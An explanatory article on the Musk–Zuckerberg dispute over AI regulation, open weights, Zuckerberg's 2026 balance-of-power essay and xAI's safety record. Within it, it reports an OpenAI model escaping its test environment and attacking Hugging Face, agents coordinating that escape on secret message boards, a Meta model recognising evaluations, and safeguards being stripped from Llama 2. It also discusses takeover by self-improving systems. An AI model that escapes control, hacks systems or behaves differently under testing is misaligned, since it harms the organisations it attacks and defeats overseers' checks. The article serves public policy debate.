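# The Musk–Zuckerberg disagreement over AI after 2017: the Senate forum, Llama, xAI and the OpenAI lawsuit

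## The 2017 quarrel, the 2023 Senate forum and California's SB 1047

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook and runs its parent company Meta, have disagreed in public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since July 2017. Their original exchange lasted ten days. Both now own companies that build large AI systems, and both have put their case to the US Senate.

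On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI should be regulated before it causes harm, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He said an agency is normally set up only years later, after people get hurt, the public protests and companies resist. He accepted that pattern for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, which harmed some people but did not threaten society as a whole. AI, he said, threatens civilisation itself, so governments cannot wait for the harm. He also argued that companies could not restrain themselves, because a firm that slows down loses to one that does not, and that only a regulator could make all of them stop and check.

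Eight days later a viewer asked Zuckerberg about this during a live broadcast from his garden. Zuckerberg called the "doomsday scenarios" of the naysayers "pretty irresponsible". IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* has the fullest text of his answer. He pointed to AI that already helped to diagnose disease and match drugs to patients, and to self-driving cars that could remove a leading cause of death. He said that arguing against AI meant arguing against those things. Axios (2017) quoted him as expecting "so many improvements in the quality of our lives" within five to ten years. On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that "His understanding of the subject is limited." Vanian (2017) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*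 that many AI experts took Zuckerberg's side at the time.

The two men were partly arguing about different things. Zuckerberg attacked the idea of slowing AI down. Korosec (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* that in August Musk denied wanting to stop AI and asked for government "insight" first and rules afterwards. But Musk had told the governors that regulators should make companies slow down until the regulators were satisfied that it was safe to proceed, so Zuckerberg was criticizing a position Musk had taken.

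It helps to take the quarrel apart into three questions:

1. Should government act before harm occurs?
2. Does releasing models openly make AI safer?
3. Who should control the strongest systems?

In 2017 Musk and Zuckerberg argued publicly only about early government action on AI. Their dispute over open release and control developed later, alongside the large language models behind today's chatbots.

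*Existential risk* from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. The worry is usually about *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. It becomes more pressing if AI systems improve their successors with little human involvement, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue its intended goals, and the dispute is partly about whose intentions should count. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

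Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it behaves. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through its owner's products or paid access. If the owner publishes the weights, the model has *open weights*, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Zuckerberg calls this *open source*, but critics dispute his use of the term, which strictly means releasing everything needed to study, rebuild and freely reuse software. On the question of control, he later argued that AI is safest when many people and institutions hold comparable systems that check one another (the *balance-of-power argument*).

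### The Senate forum of September 2023

Six years after the governors' meeting, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, made the same point about timing as Musk. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he told his guests on 13 September 2023 that if Congress waited until AI had taken hold in society, "it will have been too late". ChatGPT was less than a year old, and Schumer wanted a foundation for AI legislation that both parties could pass.

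Schumer and three co-hosts, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, brought 22 guests to the Kennedy Caucus Room. Musk and Zuckerberg sat at opposite ends of the table. The other guests included Bill Gates, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM, union leaders, civil rights advocates and one academic, the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji. Each guest had three minutes to speak before a general discussion. More than sixty senators came to listen, but the hosts kept out the public and most of the press. According to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), outsiders know the session only from official statements, remarks to reporters and leaks.

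Musk repeated the case for acting early. An attendee told Cecilia Kang of The New York Times that Musk had warned of someone wiping out civilisation, after which "all bets are off". He told reporters that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", which is a weak claim. He wanted a "referee", and Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that he thought a new regulatory agency was likely. He compared the issue to the controversy over seat belts, which was odd because in 2017 he had cited cars as an industry that government could safely regulate after harm had occurred. Raji responded in the session by questioning the safety of Tesla's Autopilot, which was under scrutiny after the deaths of some drivers. Kang's source said Musk did not respond. Raji was concerned that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from systems that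 fail people now.

Zuckerberg's position is easier to establish because Meta published his prepared text. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) agreed that Congress should engage with AI and called the government "ultimately responsible" for balancing the interests involved. He named safety and access as the two defining issues and spoke mostly about access. Meta had released Llama 2, an open-weight language model, that July, and Zuckerberg defended releasing models openly. He argued that American companies should set the technical standard that the world uses, and said the next-best open model came from Abu Dhabi. He said Meta could build in safeguards before release, for instance by choosing the training data and having testers attack the model to find its faults. He also argued that open software is more secure because more people inspect it, and that wide access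 lets smaller businesses compete.

He also qualified the claim. He said Meta's people were "not zealots", that they kept some things closed, and that they would reconsider if systems came close to superintelligence. This is a real concession, but it leaves Meta to judge when systems are that close.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a campaigner for regulating social media, challenged the argument about safeguards. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, he told the room that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 cheaply and within hours, and that the model then gave out dangerous information. Two people who spoke anonymously said Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find such information on the internet. Meta declined to comment. The notes for *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, a podcast by Harris,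 Barcay and Raskin, give Harris's account some support, as they mention criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

Harris and Zuckerberg could both have been right. If Harris described his test accurately, anyone who has the weights of an openly released model can train away its safeguards. Zuckerberg did not address this in his reply, which was about how much a model adds to what a malicious user can already find with a search engine. Llama 2 may well have added little, but later models could add more, and a company cannot recall weights that strangers have already copied. Harris also raised the question of control when he complained afterwards that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world" what counted as safe.

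Gates and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, shared the worry about security, while Altman told reporters that openness was fine for some models and perhaps wrong for some future ones. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, noted that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. This applies equally to Zuckerberg and to the sellers of closed models who considered open ones risky.

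The forum's most widely reported result was a show of hands. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that he asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. Senator Maria Cantwell confirmed this to reporters. So nobody present, including Zuckerberg, was prepared to tell the Senate that the industry should govern itself, which would have been harder to predict in 2017.

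It established little else. "A role" could mean anything from requiring a licence before a company trains a model to setting voluntary standards, so saying yes committed the executives to nothing. They immediately disagreed on the particulars. IBM's chief executive opposed licensing, which Microsoft had endorsed (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). Guests also disagreed about open models and about whether to create a new agency or use existing ones such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One attendee described broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, the closest the session came to agreement on a mechanism. Schumer did not ask whether government should act before harm or after it, the distinction on which Musk's 2017 argument rested.

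Several senators objected to the forum's format. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that Congress could already hear from executives in public hearings, where witnesses sometimes testify under oath and senators can ask hard questions. In Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), she described the alternative as billionaires lobbying behind closed doors for rules that would protect their near-monopolies. She also wanted a bill to discuss. The Republican Josh Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech"; he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already published a framework that included licensing and an independent oversight body. Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, thanked Schumer for organising the event but said that Congress "has always conducted its business in the sunshine", as quoted in Washington Examiner's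 *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation* (2023).

Schumer argued that meeting in private would make participants more candid. He wanted an "unvarnished" conversation in which no one would play to the press, and he thought ordinary hearings, built around senators' questions, were unsuited to so technical a subject. He had also invited critics of the industry from unions and civil society. His argument has some merit, since Harris and Raji did challenge Zuckerberg and Musk in person. But the public knows the day's most informative exchange only from second-hand accounts, and no senator could follow it up. Schumer told reporters that later forums would probably be public, but Miller's record describes all nine as private.

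The series ended on 6 December 2023 with sessions on national security and on "doomsday scenarios". At the doomsday session, Schumer asked each participant for a probability of doom. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. The hosts then passed the work to the Senate's committees. In October they had introduced a modest bill calling for reports on AI regulation in finance and military uses, and for a programme to reward people for finding software flaws. Schumer had spoken in September of passing legislation within "months", but a year later there was still no federal AI safety law, and the argument had moved to California.

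### A concrete bill: SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, the kind of rule that the Senate's guests had endorsed only in general terms. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024) pointed out in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that it would have set a de facto national standard, since no federal law covered the subject.

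The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol and build the means to shut a covered model down completely before they started training it. The law-firm summary in Inside Global Tech lists these requirements along with a third, protecting the model against theft and unsafe modification. Developers would have submitted their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers, put duties on the operators of large computing clusters and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

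This was close to what Musk had asked the governors for, and on 26 August 2024 he backed it. In a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he wrote that this was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. He reasoned, as he had for more than twenty years, that government should regulate AI as it does any technology that may endanger the public. His endorsement carries some weight because he had by then founded his own AI company, xAI, which the bill could have bound. However, a newcomer may also lose less than established rivals from rules that slow everyone.

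Meta opposed SB 1047. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president for policy, wrote to Wiener that the company shared the aim of safe development but that the bill required compliance with "standards that don't exist" and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported the letter. The complaint about standards had merit, since the federal AI Safety Institute was still writing its guidance.

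The more revealing complaint concerned open source. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor, correct or switch off other people's copies, as it could with a closed model it ran itself. Wiener's bill partly allowed for this by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's own control. But the developer still had to test a model and certify that it was unlikely to cause major harm, knowing that strangers would alter it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* described critics' fear that this liability would stop companies like Meta from releasing weights, and that start-ups unable to afford to train their own models would suffer most. Wiener replied that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. Yet if Harris was right about Llama 2, no safeguard that Meta built in before release could have given the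 assurance the bill required. Meta's objection is therefore hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement to the Senate that such safeguards were one of the reasons for trusting open models.

Like Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters, and Local News Matters (2024) counted the technology giants among the bill's vocal opponents. The chief executives of Microsoft and Google had attended Schumer's forum a year earlier, and Microsoft had gone further than most in favour of licensing. Researchers were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI relies, supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. The unanimous show of hands at the forum did not show how participants would respond to a bill with duties and penalties, though companies can favour regulation and still sincerely think a particular bill is bad.

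Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computation used to train them, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that it would impose strict rules on large models even for trivial functions but miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also worried that the bill could curtail innovation, and began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

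On the question Musk had raised in 2017, however, Newsom sided with the bill's author. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," he wrote, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wanted regulation grounded in empirical evidence about what AI systems can do, but did not say how much evidence he would need. Tests can provide such evidence in time, but it may instead come from accidents, and then Musk's objection applies in full. Newsom's point about small models is also a better argument for widening the bill than for having none, although a wider bill would have burdened more of the start-ups whose interests its opponents cited.

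California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. An analysis for the California Assembly called it narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch". The largest developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety protocol, as well as a transparency report for each model they release. They must also explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the signed law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bill set up a system for reporting critical incidents but set no particular standard for the developers' plans.

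## Zuckerberg's argument for open models, from Llama to his 2026 essay

SB 53 does not stop companies from publishing model weights, so Meta still decides for itself what to release, and its policy has changed more than once. It launched the first Llama in February 2023 for researchers who applied for access, but within about a week someone posted the weights on 4chan, making them available to anyone. Meta released Llama 2 to the public that July. In January 2024 Zuckerberg, who had called AI doomsayers irresponsible in 2017, announced that Meta wanted to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said it was "so irresponsible for a company to suggest it", according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*.

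The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it entered a version on a popular leaderboard that differed from the one people could download. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the response to the Llama family as middling. In June 2025, Zuckerberg set up a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a stake for $14.3 billion. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Meta kept it closed, as The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reported, though Zuckerberg said that open Muse models would come.

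On 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, alongside Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. It also promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026). Meta released that version as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. The released version has 816 billion parameters and extra safety training.

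In August, Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market, Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*. By October it no longer was, because Meta had launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, three days before the release. Wang said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". He cited both safety and capabilities, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*.

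### The dispute over "open source"

Meta's Llama models were not open source in the strict sense. Their licences banned certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and Meta withheld the training data needed to rebuild the models. In July 2024, TIME noted the objection to the usage restrictions.

Muse Glimmer has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, but Muse Spark Open does not. Under the terms described by Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, products built on Muse Spark Open must display the words "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of permitted uses, and a company that earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model in a product. The same terms cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer may safely train another model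 on them. This is hard to reconcile with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

The open-source label has legal consequences in the EU, whose AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Glimmer has a fair claim to that exemption, but Muse Spark Open's claim is much weaker because of its revenue threshold.

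The licence matters less for safety than the fact that the weights are public. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, and criminals will disregard it.

### The safety argument of 2024

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for publishing weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), which came out on the same day as Llama 3.1 405B. SB 1047 was then before the California legislature, and some open-source advocates, among them Meta's board member Marc Andreessen, feared that the federal government would in effect outlaw open models and leave a few companies in charge, according to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*. Zuckerberg divided the harm that AI might do into unintentional and intentional harm and added a point about rival states. His argument has three premises:

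1. Many people can examine an open model, so they will find and correct more of its faults. This reduces unintentional harm, from bad health advice to a future system that pursues its goals at humanity's expense.
2. If everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check people who set out to do harm.
3. Closing American models will not keep them from states such as China, which will steal them. It will mainly deprive start-ups, universities and allies.

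He concluded that open models would be safer than closed ones.

The first premise rests on an imperfect analogy with software, because nobody can read 405 billion numbers the way a programmer reads code to find the faulty line. Outsiders who have the weights can still run the model as often as they like, retrain it and measure what happens inside it, without asking the owner. They can examine closed models too, but only when the owner allows it. Meta disclosed in its *Muse Spark safety and preparedness report* that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had examined the closed Muse Spark and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed. The model often recognised tests as tests, which makes its good behaviour in them weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Meta deserves credit for publishing that, but with open weights, researchers would not have depended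 on its willingness to do so.

A fault in an open model can persist after it is found. When someone discovers a hole in open-source software, the maintainers issue a fix and users install it because they want the hole closed. Meta can also issue a corrected model, but a person who wants the old model's faults, or who has trained away its safeguards as Tristan Harris said his team did with Llama 2, will keep the old copy. Meta recommends that developers run Muse Spark Open inside a larger system with additional guardrails, but an attacker has no reason to do so. So the first premise holds for accidents among well-meaning users but hardly applies to anyone else.

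The second premise is meant to deal with those people, and it has some support in cybersecurity. In the summer of 2026, a closed model that OpenAI had not yet released escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Zuckerberg wrote in the August essay that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities. This is only one incident, but it is a strong example for his argument.

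Attackers can also download open models. Withholding the weights would not stop attackers who can get a capable model another way, but publishing them makes access easier. Zuckerberg's argument relied on large institutions having more computing power, which protects only the systems they look after. A small firm that neglects its updates gets no benefit from a government's data centre. In the August essay, he expected superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he wanted frontier companies to commit technical resources to helping the government protect critical infrastructure, but that help would not extend to the small firm.

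Zuckerberg's argument is harder to apply to biology. More computing power might help to design a vaccine against an engineered virus, but the virus would spread while people tested, manufactured and distributed the vaccine. In the August essay Zuckerberg asked for humility about this risk because there are few precedents. He pointed out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. His proposals that governments control physical materials and approve treatments faster are sensible. But he would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples", which means waiting for harm, the approach Musk objected to in 2017.

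Zuckerberg wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, as excerpted by Hasnain, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He may well be right about the intelligence services of large states. But few criminals or terrorists could steal a model from a guarded laboratory, and publishing it makes it available to all of them. Easy theft is therefore an argument for openness only if rival states are the main worry. The claim also weakens the case for Meta's present policy, because Wang's safety reason for keeping its best models closed has little force if closing them protects nothing.

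A better argument for releasing Muse Spark Open is that it adds little to what attackers already have. Lambert judged it weaker than GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models whose weights were already public. This is a stronger version of Zuckerberg's reply to Harris at the Senate forum, because the comparison is now with other models instead of a search engine. The argument would not justify releasing a model that was more capable than all others.

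### Meta's interests and a failed forecast

Zuckerberg was open about what Meta stood to gain. He wrote in the 2024 essay that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and build tools for it, and recalled that Meta had saved billions by publishing its data-centre designs. He thought competition was so intense that giving away one model would not give away a lasting advantage. Meta did not sell access to its models, so releasing them for free would not undercut its revenue.

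TIME reported that Zuckerberg suggested closed companies' warnings about open source might reflect their own business model. That suspicion is fair, and it applies to Meta too. The last of his reasons has since weakened, because he planned in his August essay to auction computing power to users who want to pay for more. The Muse licence also requires larger companies to reach an agreement with Meta.

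The 2024 essay also predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025 on, but they never were. After Llama 4, Meta introduced no new model for about a year, and *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that even Muse Spark fell short in coding and agentic work. Muse Wonder has brought Meta close to the front, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on Lambert's reading of the traditional benchmarks, but it is neither a Llama model nor open. Meanwhile, the leading open models were Chinese. Lambert wrote that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. In 2023 Zuckerberg had told the Senate that American companies should set the open standard. That has not happened, partly because of Meta's long pause.

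### From open weights to access for everyone

Zuckerberg began to qualify his case for openness in July 2025. In an open letter on what he called personal superintelligence, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" (SiliconANGLE, *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence*, 2025). He also said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, 2025). The change was less abrupt than it looked, because he had told the Senate that he would reconsider at about this stage.

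A year later, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal article of 28 July, Zuckerberg (2026) shifted his argument to the question of who would have access to superintelligence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he defended broad access as an answer to risks such as cyberattacks, but on biological risks he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment. The August essay develops the article into a full theory, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety".

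Zuckerberg's theory starts from the premise that people's values conflict, so no single system can serve them all. He called it "literally impossible" to align one benevolent superintelligence with everyone at once (quoted in Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). He would give everyone their own superintelligence and let people and institutions check one another. By this reasoning, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

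He is right that calling a system "aligned" always leaves open whom it is aligned with, and that people who promise to use absolute power kindly have a bad record. But most work on alignment is driven by the fear of a system that pursues goals nobody chose. People who disagree about schools and taxes still want to live, and a system that threatened all of them would not favour one set of values over another.

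"Access" to AI also does not always give people control over it. Someone who has a model's weights can keep using it whatever Meta decides, but Meta can change or switch off a personal agent that runs on its servers. Zuckerberg promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, but Meta could still change or withdraw the agent. He also wanted several frontier laboratories whose models have different values, which would help more with this problem. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with him that open-source AI is important but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

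The change of emphasis resolves an apparent contradiction. Zuckerberg wrote in August that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and Constantin contrasted this with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. But Zuckerberg was objecting to labs that don't release their best models in any form, and Meta launched Wonder, withholding only the weights. That decision is consistent with his 2026 argument but much harder to reconcile with his 2024 essay, in which the system's safety depended on outsiders being able to examine it.

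Zuckerberg also wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent board is to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This partly addresses Harris's complaint that Meta had decided for the whole world, though Zuckerberg controls the company and the board answers to Meta's shareholders. When Meta said in October that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds of its own safety framework, it did not mention the board.

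### A system that outgrows the others

A balance of power requires that no party become stronger than all the others combined. Zuckerberg conceded in the August essay's section on recursive self-improvement that one party might become that strong.

Zuckerberg reasoned that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not give them substantial computing power to do so will fall behind. Such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". If the system holds a share *s* of the world's computing power and gets *k* times as much intelligence from each unit as everyone else does, it outweighs the rest when *ks* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 100, a little under 1 per cent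 is enough.

Zuckerberg considered that several labs might reach this stage together and that their systems might check each other, but he did not rely on this because he saw no clear reason to expect such systems to be benevolent. He proposed that Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies build so much computing capacity that they can use enough of it for self-improvement to stay competitive while committing "the significant majority" to goals that people set.

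Directing most of the hardware is not enough by itself. Suppose people direct 90 units of computing power and self-improving systems have 10. If the hundredfold gain stays with those systems, they have the equivalent of 1,000 units. The remedy works only if the gains reach people's own agents almost as quickly. This could happen, because a lab would have good commercial reasons to pass them on. But then everyone's agents would run on designs produced by systems that Zuckerberg described as "directing and advancing" their own goals. People would have to trust those designs, which brings back the alignment problem he had set aside.

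Zuckerberg's remedy also needs every serious competitor to take part, although by his own account a lab gains by devoting more to self-improvement. Musk described the same pressure in 2017 and concluded that only a regulator could make companies hold back. Zuckerberg asked the labs to watch their systems' objectives and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour, but he proposed no body that could make them do so.

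Zuckerberg also argued that billions of people will not adopt agents they do not trust, so if billions use and scrutinise them, the labs will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Popularity is some evidence that agents do everyday jobs well, but it is little evidence of how they would behave in rare situations with much higher stakes, and Apollo's finding about Muse Spark suggests that a model may be able to detect when people are checking it.

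### The critics and Zuckerberg's best answer

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author disclosed that their fiancé works at Anthropic, accused Zuckerberg of treating safety as a matter of who holds power and neglecting whether anyone can control the systems. It cited OpenAI's agents, which had used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from the test environment. It also objected that he never explained how his framework would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic, and that his policy proposals matched Meta's commercial interests. Most AI companies' proposals also match their own interests, and the objection about irreversible harm does not depend on anyone's motives.

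Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, asked what made Meta think anyone could "control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently broken into other companies' systems. Aguirre wanted governments to pause the development of advanced AI, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

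The best answer available from the August essay is that restricting access to a model does not make it controllable. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, and its agents escaped anyway. If a few labs cannot control their systems, everyone else is worse off without comparable systems to respond with. Zuckerberg also wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can repair critical systems before the public, including any attackers, gets the finished ones.

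This is a good reply to anyone who wants a few trusted companies to keep the strongest models. It does not answer Platformer's point about a pandemic, in which comparable models may do little to help defenders in time, or Aguirre, who does not want those companies to build the models either. Zuckerberg made a separate argument against a pause. He said the United States could lose its lead over China if it delayed releases by even a month, and that falling behind would be a bigger danger to national security than any particular problem with AI. That argument depends on Chinese labs carrying on while American ones waited.

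## Musk's warnings, xAI and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, long before Zuckerberg wrote about a balance of power. He later told a jury that he had worried about safety and had not wanted companies like Google to control AI's future by themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He traced the project to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about an AI that might be sentient. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

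On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that Musk signed. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months while they agreed on safety rules. It called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. This was close to what Musk had told the governors in 2017. But he had registered X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter, and he announced xAI in July 2023.

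Musk said at xAI's launch that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but he thought a pause was unrealistic, so he preferred to take part and try to build it well. He could consistently support a pause for everyone while declining to pause alone. However, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had also said they were entering the field to make it safer, and each new competitor adds to the pressure Musk had described to the governors.

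Musk's plan for building AI well was to make it seek the truth and be as curious as possible. He reasoned that such a system would try to understand the universe and would keep humanity alive because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. One point in the theory's favour is that people can supervise an honest system more easily than a deceptive one. The main objection is that knowing what is true does not determine a system's goals. Biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. A superintelligence might also find something else more interesting than people and use their resources to study it. Even if curiosity did protect humanity, developers would still face the alignment problem of how to instil it reliably.

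### Grok's failures and xAI's safety testing

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has shown how much "truth-seeking" depends on the people who write its instructions. In May 2025 it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and began publishing those instructions so that outsiders could check them. In July Grok praised Hitler. The company apologised and blamed a code update that had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by users. That month users also found that Grok 4, asked for its opinion on a divisive subject, sometimes searched for what Musk had said about it. xAI acknowledged this and changed the instructions again.

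The most serious harm came around the start of 2026, when people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. X, his social network, announced measures to stop people from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one the following month, after researchers at rival companies had criticised it. It adopted a risk management framework in August 2025. One of the framework's tests for loss of control measured how often a model lies under pressure, and xAI's condition for deployment was a rate below one in two. That is a remarkably lenient standard for a company whose theory of safety rests on truthfulness.

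The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Meta fourth and xAI seventh out of nine companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence that the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Area | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (score) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D |
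| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |

One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on how well its models can do AI research, the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The framework names no one with decision-making authority and no group to provide advice, audits or oversight, so reviewers considered its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

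Meta did better mainly because it had considered more of the ways its models could cause harm and done more testing. Its framework did not disclose its thresholds or give the board power over releases, though Zuckerberg's promise of board approval in August 2026 would partly fill that gap. Reviewers also thought the framework's treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate, and they marked Meta down for harm to children and for suppressing dissent among its staff. They credited Meta with starting to engage with frontier risks but saw little evidence that xAI was doing so. Musk has warned about existential risk for far longer than Zuckerberg, but xAI got the same grade as Meta on it and a lower grade on almost everything else.

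The gap is small and recent. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI 1.23 points and Meta 1.06. Between then and 2026, the institute changed its measures, most recently adding two on current harms, including one for major safety incidents. That may explain part of xAI's fall from fourth place, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported.

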